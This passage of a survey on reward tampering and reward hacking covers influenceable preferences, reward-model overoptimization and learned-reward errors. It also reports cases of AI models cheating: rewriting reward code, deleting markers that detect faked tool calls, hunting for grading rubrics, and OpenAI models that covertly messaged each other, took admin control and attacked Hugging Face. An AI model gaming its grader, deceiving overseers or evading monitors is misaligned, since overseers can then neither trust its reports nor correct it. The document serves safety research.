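Even a perfectly designed learning process has no fixed target if the person's preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with what they call dynamic-reward Markov decision processes. These add the person's state of mind to the usual description of the world and let the AI's actions change that state of mind. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same event can be welcome in one and horrible in another.

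In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob rates this at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as they occur has a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 800 after ten. This is the agent that counts rewards as issued, except that the reward function it tampers with is in Bob's head.

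Carroll and colleagues prove that an AI has an incentive to change a person's reward function under fairly broad conditions. They consider a person with two possible reward functions, where a particular action permanently replaces the original one. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, an AI that maximizes the person's reactions over a long enough period will make the change. For example, if changing someone's mind reduces reward by 100 once but raises the average from 5 to 6 per step, the gains make up for the loss after 100 steps. Shortening the AI's planning period removes that incentive but may create others. An AI that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait because the loss of trust comes later.

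Planning by the present reward function would also protect Bob here if he hadn't yet seen any conspiracy theories when the AI learned his preferences. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to doubt. Planning this way can even lead the AI to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that plans by his original ambition turns him into a poet and keeps him one, even though he rates every day at −10.

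They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and find a serious weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The AI may lock in preferences they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them to grow in other ways |
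| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
| One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Someone has to decide which version is right |
| Every version the person could become | The versions may agree only on inaction |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule themselves. It allows the AI to act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The rule permits influence that everyone would welcome, such as good teaching, but it permits nothing in Bob's case. They also assume that the AI knows each possible reward function and how the person moves between them. In practice the AI would have to learn both, so the real problem is harder.

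### Does reward become the goal?

These results describe agents that try to maximize something. Everitt and colleagues call any agent that optimizes its cumulative reward a reinforcement learning agent, so their theorems don't address whether training by reward produces such an agent. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that it generally doesn't, and defended most of that position in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*.

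In Turner's account, when a robot picks up a can and receives a reward during training, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led it to pick up the can. These may concern cans, arms and bins but not reward, and over time the robot may come to pursue cans. If it later discovers a button that issues rewards, it may also realize that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting cans. It then has a reason to leave the button alone, much as many people who love their families don't try heroin. The robot is judging the future by its present aims, although nobody designed it to.

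Turner now accepts that language models weaken one part of this argument. He had reasoned that a system knows nothing about reward early in training, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that both reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and tries to influence the reward signal.

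A simple learning rule can also produce an agent that tracks reward closely. If a network chooses between two levers and only the left one gives a reward, a network with no memory learns to press left, and keeps pressing left after the reward moves to the right. But if the network remembers its recent rewards, and the reward moves many times during training, it can learn to switch levers after a few failures. It can then keep adapting this way without further training. The learning rule only strengthened successful behaviour, which in this case was following the reward. An agent that follows rewards from levers might still have no interest in rewiring them.

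*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* puts both sides of the dispute into one causal account. Training favours any motive whose behaviour earns reward, and several motives can do this equally well. An AI might want reward itself. It might want something else in the long run, and earn reward so that the developers will deploy it. Or it might have a collection of narrower drives that together happen to score well. Training can't distinguish these motives while they all produce the same actions, but they lead to different actions if the developers openly offer a high reward for bad behaviour. An AI that wants reward takes the offer, even if it expects them to retrain it afterwards, while one that wants to be deployed refuses, to avoid revealing its motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues for considering motives close to reward-seeking, which carry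 different risks.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate some of these motives by changing what a model believes. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, then trained them on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. Others learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

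A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A copy from early in the run broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. In related tests of coding style, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, but there was little or no such trend in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

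This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue what its grader rewards, which counts against the view that reward shapes behaviour without becoming a goal of the model. It doesn't establish that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks reward for some further purpose. Their promise-breaking model also finished its task and had no chance to alter the grader, so the result doesn't refute Turner's prediction. Researchers have seen language models tamper in other experiments, but some cases are hard to classify. For example, a model may overwrite a timer to make its program look fast. A commenter on Turner's essay regards the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and on that view Everitt and colleagues would call the overwriting input tampering.

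The two sides make different predictions about a switch that would set an AI's reward to its maximum. If reward has become the AI's goal, it will flip the switch as soon as it expects to get away with it. Years of good behaviour would be little evidence that it won't, because behaving well was the best way to earn reward while the switch was out of reach. On Turner's account, a robot that has come to care about cans leaves the switch alone, unless it flipped similar switches during training and training reinforced the habit. But if it foresees that its designers will retrain it to collect bottles, it may tamper to stop them, as the foreseeing agent does to protect its present function.

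An experimenter could test for both dangers by offering a trained robot a choice between cans with no reward and reward with no cans, and then giving it a chance to block a planned change to its reward function. A robot whose goal was reward would take the reward, and would block the change only if the new function gave less reward. A robot whose goal was collecting cans would take the cans, and would block any change that would stop it collecting them, however much reward the new function gave.

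## AI training experiments with fixed and learning reward sources

The formal results concern what an agent would do to a given reward function. People who train AI systems must first decide whether the reward source, the part that issues the rewards, should keep learning while the agent trains. This source might be a hand-written rule, a separate network or the agent itself. A fixed source can't drift, but it also can't correct its mistakes, even after the agent has learned to exploit them. A learning source can correct them, but only if it gets information about what the rewards should have been.

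### Creatures with inherited goals

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world of plants, trees, walls and carnivores, and populated it with creatures that each had two small neural networks. The action network decided where to move, and it learned from experience. The evaluation network took in what the creature could see, along with its health and energy, and produced a single number for how good the situation was. The creature inherited this second network, which never changed during its life. The reward for a move was the change in the evaluation:

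r = E(after) − E(before)

Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward has the same form as Ackley and Littman's, but it rewards relief from hunger instead of a rise in evaluation. Keramati and Gutkin chose the set points themselves, whereas Ackley and Littman let evolution determine what a creature found good. A creature that inherited a high evaluation for standing next to carnivores would learn to seek them out, and would probably die before it could pass that evaluation on. Selection therefore corrected the reward source from outside, but only between generations.

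Ackley and Littman gave few details and no statistics. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps. Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted 1,075 steps on average, and those that could learn but inherited nothing lasted 1,015. Populations that could evolve but not learn averaged 837 steps, fewer than the 905 for populations with random networks that never changed.

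Learning clearly helped, but adding inheritance to it gained only about 60 more steps. The runs may have been too short for evolution to produce good goals. If so, the results are weak evidence of how well a fixed reward source works after millions of years of selection.

### Training against a frozen reward model

Language model developers often make a reward source by asking people to choose the better of two answers, many thousands of times, and training a reward model to predict their choices. They can then freeze the reward model and train the policy to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this training affects the quality of the policy's answers.

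Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined true quality as its score. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They froze each small model and optimized a policy's answers against it using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one the small model scores highest, without training the policy further.

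In both cases, the small model's scores kept rising while true quality rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. This is reward hacking rather than tampering, because the policy only finds answers that the reward model overrates.

Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true quality, and d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces the gain. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The example in the table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

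| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these numbers, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from 6. The answer the reward model scored highest among 24 million would have a very high score but, on average, be no better than the policy's first attempt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

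They suggest two reasons for the shape of the curve. Every reward model makes random errors, so picking the highest-scoring answer favors answers whose scores are too high by chance. Under simple assumptions about the errors, this would slow the improvement but never reverse it. The decline probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and keep rewarding it even when answers become too long to be useful.

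Larger reward models were exploited less. Surprisingly, larger policies didn't exploit the reward model any more than smaller ones. A common safeguard, penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point, had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the quality achievable at a given distance from the starting policy, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

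Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. These results suggest that overoptimization comes from learning from a limited set of comparisons, whether or not a separate reward model is trained on them.

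### How much more data helps

A developer could try to postpone the decline by collecting more comparisons before freezing the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this can achieve. Suppose the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). A set of M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and nothing in the data says which of the remaining answers are good. So even a perfect user of the data can do no better than pick the best answer it covers. The best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, which leads to a limit:

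gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a prompt. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. A developer who wants to use the data fully without overoptimizing should therefore increase K at roughly the same rate as log M.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true quality they could reach grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exact, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the improvement by only 40 percent. Doubling the improvement achieved with 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons.

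The slow growth is well supported, since a straight line and a square root of M both fitted much worse. The exact formula is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward models. The experiments used best-of-n and a method that reweights existing answers, neither of which trains a policy. A model supplied the preferences instead of people.

The peak is also hard to find in practice. Aouad and colleagues located it by consulting the large judge at every stage. A developer who has only the frozen reward model sees its score keep rising and cannot tell when true quality has started to fall. Finding the peak requires an outside measure of quality, and a developer who has one could also use it to correct the reward model.

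### Updating the reward model during training

Gao and colleagues calculated what regular corrections might achieve. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds, and after each one collects fresh human judgements and trains a new reward model on them. For reinforcement learning, the formula becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a frozen reward model peaks at about 1.4 when d = 2.7 and falls to zero by d = 7.4. With four rounds, the gain at d = 7.4 is about 5.1. But the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good for the current policy as the first one was for the original. It also doesn't address the part of the problem that comes from random errors.

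*CoRe* (2026), a method for training video generators, shows why the developer would need to keep updating the reward model. In its experiments, training a generator against a fixed reward model raised the reward but lowered image quality. Earlier methods try to keep the generator close to its starting point, which delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. *CoRe* argues that the reward model may be accurate at first, but training pushes the generator to produce new kinds of video on which the reward model has had no feedback. The method therefore keeps refitting the reward model to the generator's current output.

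*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on counselling and creative writing, retraining a reward model on the tricks a policy had discovered did not prevent reward hacking. The retrained model chose the better answer in 78.61 percent of test cases, compared with 78.48 percent for the original, so test accuracy alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer or distrust either model. Test accuracy measures how well a reward model judges ordinary answers, but training pushes a policy towards unusual answers that the reward model judges badly.

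The method that worked better in this experiment kept a preference reward model and added penalties for particular behaviours, which it discovered and updated during training. The policy could train for longer and gave better answers that sounded more natural and less formulaic. But the method can't penalize a trick until the policy has started using it, so it suits mistakes that do little harm the first time. The researchers also tested it on only one kind of task at a time.

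### Reward models tied to known answers

In mathematics, a developer can check a reward model against the right answer. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, use this to train a policy and its reward model together. They start with a simple program that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. The answers it accepts are almost always correct. In one test, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were right. But it missed many correct answers that were in an unexpected format, and accepted only 345 of the 549 correct answers. A reward model handles unusual formats better but is easier to exploit.

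Each step of training has two stages. First, the policy writes several answers to a problem, the reward model scores them with the reference answer in view, and the policy learns from the scores. Then the reward model learns from a pair of answers. One is an answer by the policy that the program has accepted. The other is a version of it that a second language model has rewritten to reach a wrong result. The reward model adjusts its scores, R, to reduce

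loss = −log σ(R(right) − R(wrong))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. If the right answer scores 1 point higher than the wrong one, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores 3 points higher, the loss is 0.05. If a problem has no suitable pair, the reward model skips it.

Before the policy learns from the rewards, the training algorithm subtracts the average for the group of answers from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rescaling the rewards, which made the simulated cocaine user in Dezfouli's model impatient, would leave these numbers unchanged, so it wouldn't affect what this policy learns from its rewards.

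The reference answers keep the reward model from drifting, because neither network can change them. Hong and colleagues report that the method alleviated reward hacking and also improved the policy's accuracy, though by only 0.54 percent for one small model. The method may miss some reward hacking, because the wrong answers come from a second model that alters correct ones, not from the policy's own successful tricks. If the policy discovers that some odd phrase earns a high score, the reward model may never see that phrase in an answer marked as wrong. The approach also works only where somebody already knows the answer, which rules out most of what people would want a very capable AI to do.

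### Models that grade themselves

Without reference answers or fresh human judgements, a reward source has to learn from the system's own output, as in the method described in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026). At each step, the policy writes a group of answers. One part of the reward model learns the group's average reward, and another uses that average to learn to separate better answers from worse ones. The updated model then rewards the policy. This keeps the reward model trained on the kind of answers the policy currently writes.

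The reward model may still keep its original errors. Suppose it overrates flattery by 2 points, and every answer in the group is flattering. The group's average also rises by 2, so comparing each answer with the average doesn't reveal the error. Any resistance to flattery has to come from the reward model's original training on human preferences.

Yuan and colleagues went further in 2024 with self-rewarding language models, in which a single model writes answers, grades them and trains on its own preferences. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF*, this improved the model's ability both to follow instructions and to grade. Such improvement is plausible because recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one. A model that writes one good answer in five attempts can improve by learning to write more like that one. But a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia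 will give full marks to answers that repeat the error.

Shafayat and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler signal, the model's agreement with itself. Their model improved for a while and then collapsed. To see how both can happen, consider a model that answers a yes-or-no question nine times. If each answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 73 percent of the time, so rewarding answers that match the majority usually reinforces the correct answer. If the chance is only 40 percent, the majority will be right about 27 percent of the time, and the same reward usually makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

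A model can earn the highest reward with a much worse strategy, answering "1" to every question, because its answers then always agree. Gershman's agents had some protection against a similar problem because they also looked for surprise, but rewarding agreement provides none. Agreement is useful evidence about the right answer only while the model's answers still depend on the question, and the reward doesn't require that they do.

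### Mistaking means for ends

Human judgement is the usual remedy for this kind of drift, but a reward model can misinterpret even sincere human choices, because people choose partly for the sake of what comes later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may love vegetables, or she may dislike them and choose them for her health. If she dislikes them, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, while one that took her choice as a love of vegetables would cook more of them.

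The same problem arises with the rat that learned to press a lever for a light. An AI that inferred the rat's rewards from its behaviour might mistake the rat's value function for its reward function, and so fill the cage with lights but provide no sugar.

Marklund and colleagues show that this mistake can lead to the worst possible outcome, though it might seem harmless because a reward for useful intermediate steps could help an agent reach the goal. Their example has three states, which we can picture as those of a dental patient. While he waits, he gets a reward of 0 and has a small chance each day of getting an appointment. During the treatment he gets −1. The next day he gets 20, from the relief, and then he goes back to waiting until he needs another appointment.

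Suppose the daily chance of an appointment is 1 in 100. A full cycle then takes 102 days on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 a day. Now suppose an AI manages his care with a learned reward function that is correct except that it gives the treatment +1 instead of −1. The normal cycle then yields 21 per cycle under the learned function, or about 0.21 a day, whereas staying in the dentist's chair yields 1 a day. The AI will therefore keep him in the chair forever, at a true reward of −1 a day.

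The mistake can be much smaller than it looks. Marklund and colleagues describe a reward function that mixes true reward and value:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

This β is separate from the one in the overoptimization formulas. It is 0 if the learned reward function contains no value and 1 if it contains only value. In the dental example, the treatment has a very high value because relief comes right after it, so a β of just over 0.06 is enough to keep the patient in the chair. They prove that any fixed amount of mixing above zero has the same effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait for it is long enough.

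They also prove that a standard method of reward learning can produce this error even with unlimited data. The method assumes that people compare two sequences of events by adding up the rewards in each. If people also count the rewards they expect afterwards, the method misinterprets every comparison in the same way. When the comparisons cover only single steps, it learns V plus a constant, which corresponds to a β of 1. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues couldn't have revealed this problem, because their simulated judges chose between complete answers using the same score that defined true quality.

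Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Its reward function rewarded it for being about to succeed, and completing the level would have ended the game. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. An AI that has learned to find the first step rewarding might repeat it endlessly, because a cured patient would stop coming.

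The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The danger is greatest when an agent can rarely reach the goal but can stay at an intermediate step. Some confusions of this kind are harmless. If a reward function measures how much worse each action is than the best available one, rewarding the agent with that number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but agents did badly in experiments where the learned function was only approximately right.

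### Rewards that adapt to each user

Some researchers want to reward an AI for the results of its actions rather than for how humans judge the actions themselves. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that an agent rewarded by human judges can't discover strategies better than those judges can recognize. They want future agents to learn over months or years from rewards "grounded" in the world, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's report that a cake tasted good, which is a better guide to the cake's quality than the opinion of an expert who has only read the recipe.

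A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general-purpose assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and produce the reward. It might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who asked to get fitter, or use exam scores for one who wanted to learn Spanish. The network would learn from the user's satisfaction to choose and combine such measurements better.

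Adjusting the weights on a fixed list of measurements is, in the terms used for animals, a many-parameter change. A network that can build new combinations from anything it observes comes closer to learned reward content. But Silver and Sutton note that one could view the user's feedback as a single overall reward function, and the adaptable reward function as a means of maximizing it. On that view, the outer reward source stays fixed while the inner one learns.

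They see this as a safety benefit. If an agent were making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits a loophole, but add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

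People are already trying to build agents of this general kind. Silver now runs the company Ineffable Intelligence. Its investors Huang and Lin describe its aim in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as building a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn in this way, but thinks their plan for its goals would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he describes how a very capable agent could maximize the rewards they suggest. It could force the user to exercise all day, or take the step counter and attach it to a paint shaker. It could bribe the examiner to raise a Spanish score. If the reward depended on signs of happiness or distress, the agent could make people produce whichever signs raised the reward.

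Byrnes thinks that letting the reward function adapt doesn't help. He imagines it as a weighted combination of 100 measurements, with a small learning system that adjusts the weights whenever the user presses a button marked "good" or "bad". If every possible combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, it doesn't matter how the system chooses between them. Byrnes calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". If the overall goal is the button presses, the agent can get what it wants by controlling the person who presses. Armstrong and colleagues would call such a learning process riggable.

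He argues from examples, which don't prove that every combination is dangerous, and admits that he is interpreting a vague description. He also assumes an agent that can coerce people and get away with it. For a weaker agent, good advice may well be the easiest way to increase a user's fitness score. If the agent attached the step counter to a paint shaker instead, the user would notice and complain, so Silver and Sutton's corrections should work in that situation.

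Byrnes accepts this for present-day systems. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change the reward function and try again. He expects this to keep working for some time, and to make a lot of money. It stops working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. Everitt and colleagues' foreseeing agent planned around a correction on a small scale by stopping its designers from changing its reward function. Silver and Sutton want agents that plan over years, and the better an agent is at this, the more easily it could anticipate such a correction.

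Even a well-chosen reward function might correct an agent too late. Byrnes points out that an agent uses its learned value function to judge a plan before acting, and receives the reward only afterwards. If the agent wrongly expects a good result from copying itself to another computer or editing its reward function, a bad reward afterwards may not undo the damage.

One way to reduce the danger is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent with that goal has little reason to spend years gaining power. But Byrnes notes that it would also be unable to make good long-term plans, which is much of what Silver and Sutton hope to gain. He suspects that a safe reward function for such agents exists, because some people are both very capable and kind. He attributes their kindness to innate social drives in the human reward function, but nobody yet understands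 those drives well enough to write them as code.

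## Reward tampering observed in AI systems

Byrnes imagines agents that edit their own reward functions or control the people who give them feedback. Language models have already altered the code or records used to score them, but few cases are documented, and the clearest come from experiments. Models have far more often cheated without changing the scoring, for example by finding a leaked answer, which is reward hacking rather than tampering.

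### A model that rewrote its reward code

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. In later tests, some of the models tampered with the reward function itself by rewriting the code that computed their reward, although nobody had trained them to do that. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at less than 1 percent of trials in environments the models hadn't trained in. Retraining the models not to game the simpler environments didn't eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless.

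Even a low rate of reward tampering can matter during training. If a model rewrites its reward in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, it will do so about 1,000 times in a training run of a million attempts. Each time, the high reward strengthens whatever led to it, so tampering too rare to show up in a short test could become common by the end of the run.

Uuk and colleagues recommend caution about whether the experiment measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. Their main concern is that ordinary training may never take a model through such a sequence of environments. The experiment therefore shows that small cheats can lead to tampering, but not how often they would in practice.

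### An agent that removed the evidence of its errors

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites the program around its language model but leaves the model itself unchanged. The system keeps an archive of versions, scores each one, and has archived versions produce modified copies of themselves.

In one run, the researchers wanted the agent to fix a fault. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a fake record of using a tool instead of using it. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To detect this, the agent's program added special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

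Each version of the agent could earn up to 2 points on each of three tasks, and its score was the average. After 150 rounds of modification, the best version that had made genuine progress scored 1.67, or 5 points out of 6. Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers, which it had been instructed not to change. The model could still fake its tool use, but the checker could no longer detect it.

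The checking code was intact, so this was tampering with inputs, like the robot that tapes a picture over its camera lens. The researchers had hidden that code from the agent, and found that such cheating was more common when the code was visible. So the agents seem to have exploited what they could see of the checker, but hiding it wasn't enough to stop them.

It's unclear whether this agent was trying to deceive anyone. A comment in the edited program describes the change as a new format for the record. An agent that made the edit just to tidy up would have received the same perfect score, and the system selects for high scores whatever their cause. Selection can therefore produce tampering without any version of the agent wanting a higher score.

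### Cheating by newer models

In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR documented 44 incidents of cheating, overreach and similar behaviour, and that 16 percent of the successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. These figures may be too low because the companies could redact information or withdraw from the exercise without explanation, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges.

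*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects more figures from the same year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one METR test, often by looking for the grading rubric. The software company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts at coding problems by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that in 63 percent of the successful ones, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Both are reward hacking rather than reward tampering, because the models looked for answers but did not change how their work was graded.

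OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in June 2026 that METR (2026) couldn't reliably measure its abilities. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR estimated Sol's at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. On one task Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. This was reward hacking rather than tampering, but it damaged the measurement about as badly as tampering would have.

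The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, where a model has to find a secret string of characters without leaving a permitted area. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not consistently try more or less often. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible, the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, but failed. If the model was looking for the answer, this was attempted reward hacking, but access to those systems might also have allowed reward tampering.

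Impossible tasks are useful for measuring cheating because a model can't pass them honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of cheating:

| Type of impossible task | Model | No warning | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
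| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every condition, and the warning worked better on it, but it still cheated on one in five of the coding problems when warned. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. Fabricated results count as tampering with inputs if a grader relies on them as a record of what happened.

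The most serious incident began inside OpenAI, where models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, according to Rogero. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later had administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026, then revoked the models' access and continued training them. Days later the models found another way to communicate, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deliberately removed or weakened the models' usual safeguards for the tests.

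Breaking into another company to get test answers is still reward hacking in the sense used here, however serious the crime. The classification describes only what happened to the reward, not how much harm the agent did. METR and Redwood Research later published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But according to Fortune, OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so the analysis leaves out most of the two months before the attack.

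### What else changes in a model that learns to cheat

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues suggests that learning to exploit a faulty test can change a model's behaviour more widely, so fixing the test may not be enough. Rogero reports that models which learned to reward hack during training became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested such a model only by chatting with it could easily have thought the problem was solved.

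A different remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. The developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model still cheats, but because it is following instructions, training doesn't reinforce disobedience. Rogero cautions that researchers don't understand well why this works, that later research has found gaps in it, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only alongside other safeguards.

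Choosing an agent's reward function may not be enough to determine its values. Two models rewarded for the same cheating can learn very different things from it, depending on what the developer told them beforehand.

Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in models that had already learned to cheat on coding tests. They gave these models the same kind of coding-style test as o3, with invented documents about what the grader preferred. When the grader's supposed preference was reversed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed its use of a style by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to reward hack changed by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15. The style had nothing to do with cheating, so these models seem to have learned to follow the grader more generally.

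Penalizing cheating during training discourages only the kinds a monitor can detect, and training continues to reward the rest. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments in which penalties prevented the hacks that the monitor caught, but the model still learned the others. Rogero describes a similar problem with monitors that read a model's written reasoning. When developers use such a monitor as part of the reward, the model can learn to hide its intentions and continue cheating.

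### Seeking reward or finishing the task

A model might cheat to get reward, or to finish a task by whatever means work. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

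Some models may also have misunderstood the rules. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. In another benchmark, which Rogero cites, 72 percent of reward hacking episodes included explicit reasoning about the exploit, and the models often presented it as legitimate problem-solving.

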